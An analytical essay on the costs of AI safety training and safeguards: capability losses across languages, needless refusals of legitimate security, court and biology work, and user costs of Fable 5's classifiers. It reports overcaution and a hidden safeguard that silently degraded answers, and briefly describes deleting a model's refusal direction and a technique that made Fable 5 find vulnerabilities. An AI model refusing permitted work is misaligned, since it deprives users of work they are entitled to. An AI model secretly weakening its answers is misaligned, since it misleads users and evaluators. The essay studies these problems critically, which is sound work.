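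The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Yoon, Park and Ritter's matched pair of Qwen3 8B models, one with safety training and one without, would be a good starting point. A researcher could compare the models' ECE on harmless factual questions, then ask each model for ideas 50 times and count the distinct ones. Repeating this on several pairs trained with different seeds would show whether any difference was larger than the noise from training.

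### Why guessing rates don't measure a safety loss

Published guessing rates may look like a substitute for this experiment. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience and reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer fully correctly. It doesn't measure how many such questions there are. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a rate of 100%. One that gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 50%, though it gave three times as many wrong answers.

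Comparing two companies' models doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test, but the two models differ in size, training data and much else besides safety training. Developers also have reasons unrelated to safety to encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that a benchmark rewards attempting every question if it gives credit for right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones.

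A safety intervention can even make the rate look better. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50% (20 out of 40). A new classifier then blocks 10 questions that the model would have answered correctly. If the evaluator counts those as not attempted, the rate falls to 40% (20 out of 50), even though the user gets 10 fewer right answers and just as many wrong ones.

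## Are the losses larger in languages other than English?

Safety training can reduce a model's capability far more in other languages than in English. In one experiment, it lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by 1 point in English and 19 in Swahili. But other training methods caused almost no loss in any language, and some models add more unwanted warnings when they write in English. Few researchers have tested a model in each language before and after safety training, so most published gaps between languages can't be attributed to that training.

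### How English safety data could harm other languages

Most safety examples are in English, but a model uses the same parameters for every language, and training changes those parameters to suit the examples. If a change makes the model worse at Swahili, training on English data won't correct it. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) describes this kind of forgetting in models fine-tuned to translate, which became worse at language pairs missing from the training data, partly because they no longer wrote in the language requested. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, are probably most at risk because the model is weak in them to begin with.

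Removing knowledge in English can also make a model answer in the wrong language. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), Llama 3.1 tended to answer English questions in Spanish after unlearning with English data alone. The proposed explanation is that the training made certain English words less likely, and the model could meet the training objective by writing the same thing in another language.

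Needless refusals could also rise because the model understands the language poorly. A model with weak Telugu may mistake a harmless question for a harmful one, or refuse because of one alarming word when it can't follow the rest of the sentence.

Training on English safety data doesn't always reduce capability more in other languages than in English. Yoon and colleagues trained a Qwen model with and without 20,000 English safety examples. A judge model preferred the English answers of the version trained without them, but not its Chinese answers.

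### What an average hides

Suppose a model loses 1 point in each of nine languages and 21 points in a tenth. The average loss is 3 points. If the developer weights each language by its number of users, and 1% of users write in the tenth, the average is 1.2 points. Neither average shows that the model has become much worse for those users.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, published scores for each language that show the same problem in real models. They trained four models on safety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, using more than ten methods. The table shows how preference training to favour safe answers over unsafe ones affected Llama 3 8B. MMMLU is a translation of the MMLU knowledge test, and MGSM is a translated set of 250 school mathematics problems.

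| Language | In the safety data? | MMMLU before | MMMLU after | MGSM before | MGSM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 62.5 | 61.6 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Chinese | yes | 51.2 | 47.4 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| Bengali | yes | 38.5 | 30.7 | 38.4 | 40.0 |
| French | no | 55.3 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| Thai | no | not tested | not tested | 60.4 | 46.8 |
| Telugu | no | not tested | not tested | 33.2 | 19.2 |
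| Swahili | no | 36.4 | 17.4 | 30.4 | 34.8 |
| Yoruba | no | 30.6 | 13.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Average of all languages tested | | 48.2 | 41.5 | 56.0 | 53.1 |

The average mathematics score fell by 3 points, while the scores in Thai and Telugu each fell by about 14. Those two drops are too large to be chance, even with only 250 problems.

The Swahili and Yoruba losses on MMMLU matter to users, but forgotten facts don't explain most of them. Both scores ended well below the 25% expected from guessing, so forgetting can explain at most about 11 of the 19 points lost in Swahili and 6 of the 18 lost in Yoruba. The model probably lost the remaining points by giving responses that the scorer couldn't read, perhaps refusals or answers in the wrong format. Its Swahili mathematics score didn't fall, which also suggests that it could still read the language.

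A model can lose capability in a language even when the safety data includes that language. When Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to imitate safe answers, its MMMLU score rose by 1 point in English but fell by 13 in Bengali and 11 in Arabic, although the data covered both Bengali and Arabic.

On MGSM, the same training seemed to raise Qwen's average by almost 9 points, even though its Swahili score fell by 8. Almost half of the gain came from English, where the score rose from 51.6% to 92.8%. The English baseline was probably faulty, because *ACTR* (2026) reports an average of 85% for the untrained Qwen3 8B on MGSM over five languages, including English. The low baseline therefore probably inflated the average gain.

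### Which methods avoid the loss?

Qin and colleagues' own method caused almost no loss. One copy of the model receives a harmful request in both English and the target language, and reasons in English before it answers. A second copy receives the request only in the target language and is trained to match the first. Llama's MMMLU average stayed at 48.2, and its Swahili score fell by 0.2 points. This fits the earlier evidence that training a model on its own outputs does less damage than training it on text from other sources.

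They also tested a competing method, *MPO*, which lowered the Swahili score by only 0.5 points. *MPO* (2025) attributes such small losses to a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. The penalty can't fully explain them, because ordinary preference training normally includes a similar one and still produced the losses in the table.

Other before-and-after results are mixed. *ACTR* reports that average MMMLU and MGSM scores over five languages held steady or rose after safety training in two models, but the five were English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), safety training that updated all the parameters lowered MGSM scores the most, but LoRA, which had protected reasoning well in English, also lowered them noticeably in every model.

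### Needless refusals before and after training

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured refusals instead of knowledge. They took harmful English requests, replaced the dangerous words with blanks, translated the sentences and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless words. They then trained several models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that four assistants refused in a separate test in 60 languages.

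| Model | Before | After imitation training | After further preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |

Safety training greatly increased needless refusals in Olmo and reduced them in the newer Apertus. An English test could have missed the problem in Olmo. After imitation training, Olmo's refusal rate on the English OR-Bench fell from 52.5% to 26.4%, while its refusals in the multilingual test rose tenfold. The two tests also used different prompts, so language may not fully explain the difference.

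Some of these refusals may also have been correct. Safety experts who spoke the languages natively or fluently agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, often because a softened prompt still read as harmful. The table gives only averages over all the languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested general capability only on MMLU and GSM8K, where Llama lost 8 and 16 points, but neither score shows what happened in Swahili or Thai.

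### Why a gap in a finished model proves little

Most multilingual studies test only the finished model. To measure the extra loss in a language, a researcher also needs the earlier scores:

$$E = (B_\ell - A_\ell) - (B_{\text{en}} - A_{\text{en}})$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are the scores before and after safety training, in language $\ell$ and in English. For Llama's MMMLU scores in Swahili, $E$ is 19.0 − 0.9, or 18.1 points. Swahili was 26.1 points behind English before safety training, mainly because of what the model had learned in pretraining, and 44.2 points behind afterward. Testing only the finished model would not show how much of that gap came from safety training.

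This limits what we can conclude from *TukaBench* (2026), a test in English and several African languages. Models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts, and they gave more irrelevant or incoherent answers in the African languages than in English. The refusals look like a loss caused by safety training, but the incoherent answers could just as well come from weak language skills.

A finished model can also refuse less in a low-resource language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models often answered harmful requests in these languages while also answering harmless ones. Speakers of these languages therefore get less protection, but not necessarily more needless refusals.

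### Criminal court work in four languages

Comparisons between languages within a finished model are more informative when they use the same text in each language. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built such a test from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The court's staff use small models on its own machines to draft translations and summaries of documents that often describe violent and sexual crimes.

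The study used the 100 most disturbing of 648 candidate passages, each prepared in German, French, Italian and English. Each version appeared in 13 requests for a translation or a summary, making 5,200 requests in total. Five open models responded to every request three times. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each response was a refusal and whether it contained a warning about the content.

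Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. GPT-OSS 20B refused 7.0% of translations and 14.7% of summaries, and the other three models almost never refused. Gemma 4 31B, however, attached a warning to 26.5% of its translations. An ordinary refusal test would have counted these translations as full compliance, but court staff may see such a warning as an attempt to influence how they judge the case. The table gives the percentages for translations by output language.

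| Translation into | Llama refusals | GPT-OSS refusals | Llama warnings | Apertus 70B warnings | Gemma warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.9 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| French | 13.6 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 23.4 |
| Italian | 4.6 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 20.2 |
| English | 5.4 | 4.4 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 41.2 |

No language is worst on every measure. Llama refused to write French seven times as often as German, but all three models that added warnings did so most often in English. Writing the instruction in the language of the source passage rather than the language of the translation multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS, which would raise a 5% chance of refusal to roughly 8% and 12%, respectively.

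These rates are for unusually hard passages, not the court's usual material. None of the passages was originally written in Italian or English, and machine translation may have made some versions milder or harsher than others.

The judges agreed almost perfectly about refusals and fairly well about warnings. Wuhrmann and colleagues also asked them whether the model had softened explicit details ("sanitization"), but for translations their agreement was barely better than chance. The judges' quality scores were usually within a point of each other, but the judges disagreed about which output language was worst. Wuhrmann and colleagues therefore dropped sanitization and quality as measures of the loss. That was the right decision, but it leaves out the losses that may matter most to a court, since a translation that omits part of an assault without any indication is more dangerous than an obvious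 refusal.

A one-sentence system prompt saying that Llama was an assistant at the court halved its refusals on a sample of 500 requests. A longer prompt that explicitly allowed disturbing content mainly reduced its warnings.

Deleting the refusal direction from the model's parameters ended all refusals and cut warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%. Since refusals disappeared in every language, the gap between French and German must have come from Llama's refusal behaviour and not from poor French. The change had little effect on general knowledge, but the model complied with 55.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 14.5%. A court might accept the extra compliance on a machine only its staff can use, but for a public chatbot the benefit wouldn't justify the risk.

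### When tests and judges change language

The court study could rely on its judge models to recognise refusals, although nobody checked their labels against human ones. Judge models have done much worse in other languages and tasks. In the project behind the Telugu deepfake example, government AI institutes tested two open models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). People disagreed with the judge model on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on under 5% in four others.

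In the Japanese results, the judge missed enough refusals to badly distort the refusal rates. Human annotators found 152 refusals among one model's 400 responses to a set of safety prompts, and the judge recognised only 67 of them. For the other model, it recognised 150 of 224. The judge's refusal rates would therefore be 17% and 38%, compared with 38% and 56% from the human annotators. The judge missed a larger share of the first model's refusals, so each model would need its own correction.

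Culture explains some of the judge's errors. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, since an outright "no" can seem rude, and the judge usually missed refusals that didn't come at the start of a response. In Swahili, by contrast, it labelled more responses as refusals than people did. A ranking of these languages by the judge's refusal rates would therefore partly reflect its errors.

Translating the prompts created other false results:

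- One prompt asked a model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish. The Malay version spelled it "Helo", and the model refused because that isn't an English word.
- An English prompt about *forging* handwriting became a Malay prompt about *copying* it, which sounds harmless.
- A Telugu prompt asked about the ethnicity of a named pupil at a Japanese school. The model garbled the name into that of a bank and a high school, then refused on privacy grounds. A refusal count would credit it with a sound decision about a question it hadn't understood.

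Models also often replied in the wrong language. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of responses in one Japanese test were in English. A judge that can read English may accept these answers even though they are useless to users who can't.

Safety scores can hide the same problem. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with their own safety method, then recorded a failure rate of 64% on harmful Swahili requests. Unsafe answers made up 7 percentage points of that, and nonsense or irrelevant replies made up the other 57.

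### What a sound test needs

Native speakers should write the prompts, or at least rewrite translated ones, so that each request sounds natural and is equally harmless in every language. The choice of languages also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) provides 8,400 prompts in seven languages, but Neuwinger and colleagues note that it omits low-resource ones. Anthropic's seven-language test of harmless requests doesn't cover Swahili, Bengali or Yoruba either.

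Evaluators should test the same two models, one with the safety intervention and one without, on the prompts in every language. A copy trained with the same amount of compute as the intervention, but on ordinary data in the same languages, would be a useful control. Qin and colleagues did not have one. Evaluators should also investigate any implausible baseline score, such as Qwen's score in English mathematics, before calculating a loss from it.

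People who read the language need to check the judge's verdicts on answers from both models. Qin and colleagues had annotators check over 1,900 responses, but only in English machine translation. That can show whether the judge recognises an unsafe answer, but not whether the original Swahili made sense. Separate labels for refusals, misunderstandings and replies in the wrong language would keep evaluators from mistaking weak language skills for caution or danger.

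Finally, evaluators should report the loss for each language with its margin of error. If the two models' scores differ on 10% of MGSM's 250 problems, the loss in one language has a 95% interval of about ±4 points. The difference between that loss and the loss in English has an interval of about ±5.5 points if the two errors are independent. MGSM can reveal a collapse like the one in Thai, but it would take thousands of questions in a language to show that the loss was no more than a point or two larger than in English.

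## What costs do users bear that scores leave out?

A benchmark score doesn't show how often a safeguard interrupts people's work, how much time and money they lose to the interruptions, or who loses the most. The evidence suggests that most users lose little, while people in a few professions, mainly biology and computer security, lose much more. Nobody seems to have measured how much less work they finish as a result.

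### Sessions, users and professions

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show how the interruptions are spread across users. Suppose 1,000 people have 20 sessions each, and safeguards trigger in exactly 5% of the 20,000 sessions. If every session carries the same risk, a user has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of being interrupted at least once. If the 1,000 interrupted sessions all belong to 50 biologists, safeguards trigger in every session those biologists have and in none of the other 950 people's sessions.

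| | Same risk for everyone | All on 5% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions interrupted | 5% | 5% |
| Users interrupted at least once | 64% | 5% |
| Interrupted sessions per affected user | 1.6 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The second column was probably closer to the truth, because Fable 5 at first passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The 5% also includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

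A session rate can fall because the safeguard has driven people away. If biologists learn that Fable 5 never answers them and stop using it, their sessions disappear from the total and the rate improves. Developers should therefore publish the number of active users in each field next to the rate.

Averages can mislead within a single field too. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The gains were mostly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks had come from everyday questions and 100 from researchers. Cutting the 900 to 50 would reduce the total by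 85%, even though researchers would have as many fallbacks as before.

Developers could already report much of this. For each refusal category in its API, such as cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic could publish the share of users affected, how many of their sessions the classifier interrupted, and how many of a random sample of flagged requests were harmless. It could estimate the effect on each profession by asking a sample of users what they do for a living.

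### Delay, price and access

Several other costs need their own measurements:

| Cost | What to record |
|---|---|
| Delay | Time to the first words and to a finished task, including declined attempts |
| Price | Total charge per finished task, including declined attempts |
| Interruption | Share of long tasks that stop, and the time a person needs to restart them |
| Access checks | Days until a decision, and the share of legitimate applicants who give up or fail |
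| Data retention | Share of organisations whose own rules keep them from using the product |
| Lost or moved work | Share of flagged tasks that users drop or finish with another model |

Fallback adds delay because the second model starts only after the first has declined. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, the API limits this delay by sending later requests in the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. As a result, the weaker model also handles requests that Fable 5 would have answered. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets a refusal.

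The price depends on why the classifier objected. Anthropic charges for a refused request about biology even if Fable 5 hasn't written a word, but not for one about cybersecurity. It says that charging disrupts large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards, and that it charges only in categories with few false alarms. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives the prices at launch as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Fable 5, and half that for Opus 4.8. A request with 100,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer would then cost:

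| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers | $1.10 |
| Fable 5 refuses on biology grounds, Opus 4.8 answers | $1.55 |
| Fable 5 refuses on cybersecurity grounds, Opus 4.8 answers | $0.55 |
| The user goes to Opus 4.8 directly | $0.55 |

The biologist pays 41% more than an answer from Fable 5 would cost, and almost three times what the answer from Opus 4.8 usually costs. If Fable 5 stops partway through an answer, the user also pays for the part it wrote.

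Long conversations add another expense when a request moves to a fallback model. Each model needs its own stored copy of the earlier text to reread it cheaply, so the fallback model has to build a new one. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this. Anthropic's retry tools apply the refund automatically, but developers who write their own tools have five minutes to claim it.

Long tasks are especially likely to be interrupted because the classifiers check everything the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that a file, a search result or a stored memory can trigger a block, even if the user typed nothing sensitive. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, after which the same material may trigger another block. Users can turn automatic switching off, but a flagged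 request then pauses the conversation, so an agent left running overnight might stop after ten minutes.

People with a professional need can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks security staff for details of their organisation and work, and aims to reply within seven business days, which is a long wait during an attack. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds applicants' identity documents and selfies. Individuals can get only the lowest of three levels of access. Anthropic may turn down organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, or that work where a government could force them to share their access.

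Data retention affects even users who never trigger a classifier. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days by default to detect attacks that span many requests. It says it won't train models on the data and that it logs every time a person looks at it. A law firm that has promised clients that no outside company will store their documents still couldn't use the product, and trigger rates wouldn't reflect its absence. In September, Anthropic introduced an alternative for businesses that it says can protect data as well as not keeping it would.

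Users who move their work elsewhere are also hard to count. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. Claude Code found one with a one-line fix before a safeguard stopped the work, and the engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, says customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. A researcher could measure this switching by following a group of users for several weeks and asking what happened to each flagged task.

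### Degraded answers without a notice

Users can only work around a safeguard if they know it has triggered. For about a day and a half after its June 9 launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that Anthropic designed to be invisible. If a classifier detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, which says the methods included altering the user's prompt and using "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity). Anthropic disclosed the policy in the 319-page card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch post didn't mention it.

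*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. This average could also hide a heavy burden on a few users. If all the affected traffic came from one organisation in a thousand, and those organisations each had an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken 30% of the answers they received.

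Anthropic did this because it didn't want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Secrecy has some logic, since a rival who sees a block learns which wording to change. But some critics accepted Anthropic's other restrictions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected to the hidden filter.

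By the evening of June 10, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred no restriction.

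Making an intervention visible to users can be worthwhile even if it causes more false alarms. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, while one who unknowingly receives weakened code may blame the idea behind an experiment or spend a day looking for the bug. If a visible false alarm wastes ten minutes and a hidden one wastes eight hours, 48 visible false alarms waste as much time as one hidden one. Hidden false alarms are also harder for the developer to correct, because the people they affect don't know to report them.

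Hidden degradation also makes outside evaluations unreliable. Suppose Fable 5 normally solves 80% of a set of AI research tasks but only 50% with the safeguard active. An outside evaluator would measure 50% and conclude that the model was mediocre at AI research. Governments and safety researchers watch this skill closely because it could speed up AI development, so underestimating it is dangerous. A general benchmark wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the safeguard affected 0.03% of the benchmark's tasks and lowered success on them by 30 points, the total score would fall by about 0.01 points.

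Anthropic's API reports when it switches to a fallback model, which lets Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, record which model produced each answer. Evaluators can then separate the two models' work. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that companies should take guarantees about how they run their models as seriously as their published descriptions of how the models should behave. Without such guarantees, a published score might not describe the model that customers receive.

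### What do the complaints show?

Fable 5 blocked some requests needlessly. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, though the same question soon got a normal answer. it-daily's *False Positives* reports that programmers had requests blocked over words such as "hook" and "unsafe", the second of which is an ordinary keyword in Rust.

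These reports show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. People have more reason to post about a harmless question being blocked than about one being answered. Retelling can also distort the numbers. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* presents the rate for all safeguard triggers as the rate for blocking a greeting, which Anthropic never reported.

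A study of security defenders gives a better idea of frequency because it started from real requests, whether or not a model had refused them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students' requests served a legitimate defensive purpose, but the three models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The task made an even bigger difference:

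| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases and counted vague or evasive help as refusal. They call their rates upper bounds because, in a check of 200 responses, the search flagged 50% as refusals and people only 35%. That doesn't follow, because the search also missed some refusals. The figures imply that people judged 35 of the 100 flagged responses not to be refusals but found 5 refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. The full data contain far more unflagged responses than flagged ones, so missed refusals matter more there. Applying both error rates to the full data gives a refusal rate of about 12.3%, almost exactly the original figure. Because the check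 found so few missed refusals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 18%.

Explaining the purpose of a request seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Those requests might have been more sensitive to begin with, so Campbell and colleagues also had a model remove the mentions, and the rate fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the mentions themselves led to some refusals, but the percentages imply only about 135 such requests, so the drop amounts to roughly 11 refusals. A smaller experiment, *Saying "for AI safety research" made models refuse more*, found a similar effect in two of four models. Attackers also claim to have permission, so models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. A verified account would be more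 reliable evidence of authorisation than a sentence in the prompt.

All three models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current products. The study also counted refusals but not their effect on the defence. Campbell and colleagues say they calculated whether teams that got more refusals scored worse in the competition, but they don't give the result. Likewise, the tests with protein designers' requests and Swiss court documents show which harmless work models refuse or add warnings to, but not whether professionals finish less of it.

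### Experiments on users and completed work

Experiments can isolate the effect of a refusal on users, though so far they have mostly measured feelings. *Let Them Down Easy!* had 480 people in the US rate a total of 3,840 responses to sensitive-sounding requests. Each participant imagined having an innocent motive for some requests and a malicious one for others, and saw either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal to each request. Every kind of refusal lowered ratings of helpfulness and satisfaction and made people less willing to use the system again. The motive made almost no difference.

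The refusal that participants liked best was a deliberately vague reply that seemed cooperative and never admitted to withholding anything. It did less than half the damage of a blunt refusal, and participants even rated it as more transparent. Satisfaction ratings therefore favour the kind of concealment that made Fable 5's hidden safeguard harmful. Participants only imagined needing the answer, so they had no reason to discover that it was useless. Someone who had to follow the advice would probably have rated it differently.

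In earlier work that Li and colleagues review, people also considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explained or redirected. Developers can use these findings to word refusals, but can learn little from them about how many hours users lose to refusals.

A randomised trial of safeguards would measure completed work directly, but there doesn't seem to be one. The nearest study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for a series of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial varied access to AI, not the strictness of its safeguards, so it can't show how safeguards affect users' work. It does show that good benchmark scores don't guarantee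 more finished work, which is a reason to measure the work itself.

Anthropic is well placed to run the missing trial. It could recruit security professionals it has already approved and randomly assign each of their tasks to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity classifiers. It would record how many tasks people finished, how well they did them, and how much time and money they spent, counting abandoned tasks as unfinished. If the tasks were independent, about 350 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in completion from 70% to 60%. When Anthropic next relaxes a classifier for the public, it could also give the new version to a random half of users a few weeks early.

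### What users get in return

Fallback to an Opus model burdens users much less than refusal, because most people can still get a useful answer. Comparing benchmark scores with and without fallback shows how much lost capability it can recover. Fallback helps least with work that only the stronger model can do.

Access programmes can recover some of the remaining loss. Besides the one for security staff, Anthropic now runs a verification programme that gives life scientists models with looser biology safeguards. The value of these programmes depends on how many legitimate users apply, how many are approved and how long they wait. The number approved isn't enough to judge that value, because it leaves out people who needed access but never applied.

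Safeguards can also make a release possible. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld an earlier model of the same class from the public because it considered the safeguards inadequate. The company says that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and its earlier decision makes this credible. If the realistic alternative was no Fable 5 at all, a programmer gained a better model in June, and a biologist whose requests all went to Opus 4.8 got roughly what was available before. The biologist lost a great deal compared with an unrestricted Fable 5. Both comparisons are valid, but the comparison with no release is the right one for judging whether Anthropic should have launched when it did.

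The early interruptions also declined fairly quickly. Before the launch, an Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected needless fallbacks to decline (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). By September, Anthropic reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, in addition to the improvement in biology. Without the starting rate, however, we can't tell how many interruptions remain.

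Users also benefit when safeguards prevent harm, including harm to themselves. Suppose safeguards cost users $50 million a year in lost work, and a major cyberattack would do $10 billion of damage. The safeguards then break even if they lower the yearly chance of such an attack by half a percentage point. These figures are invented, and the real reduction is very hard to estimate. The estimate should count only prevented attacks that criminals couldn't carry out with another model, and subtract any attacks that succeed because a safeguard delayed the defenders.

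The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in late June illustrates the difficulty. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so blocking Fable 5 probably prevented little direct harm. But the classifier may have helped persuade the government to lift the controls, which had left users without Fable 5 for almost three weeks.
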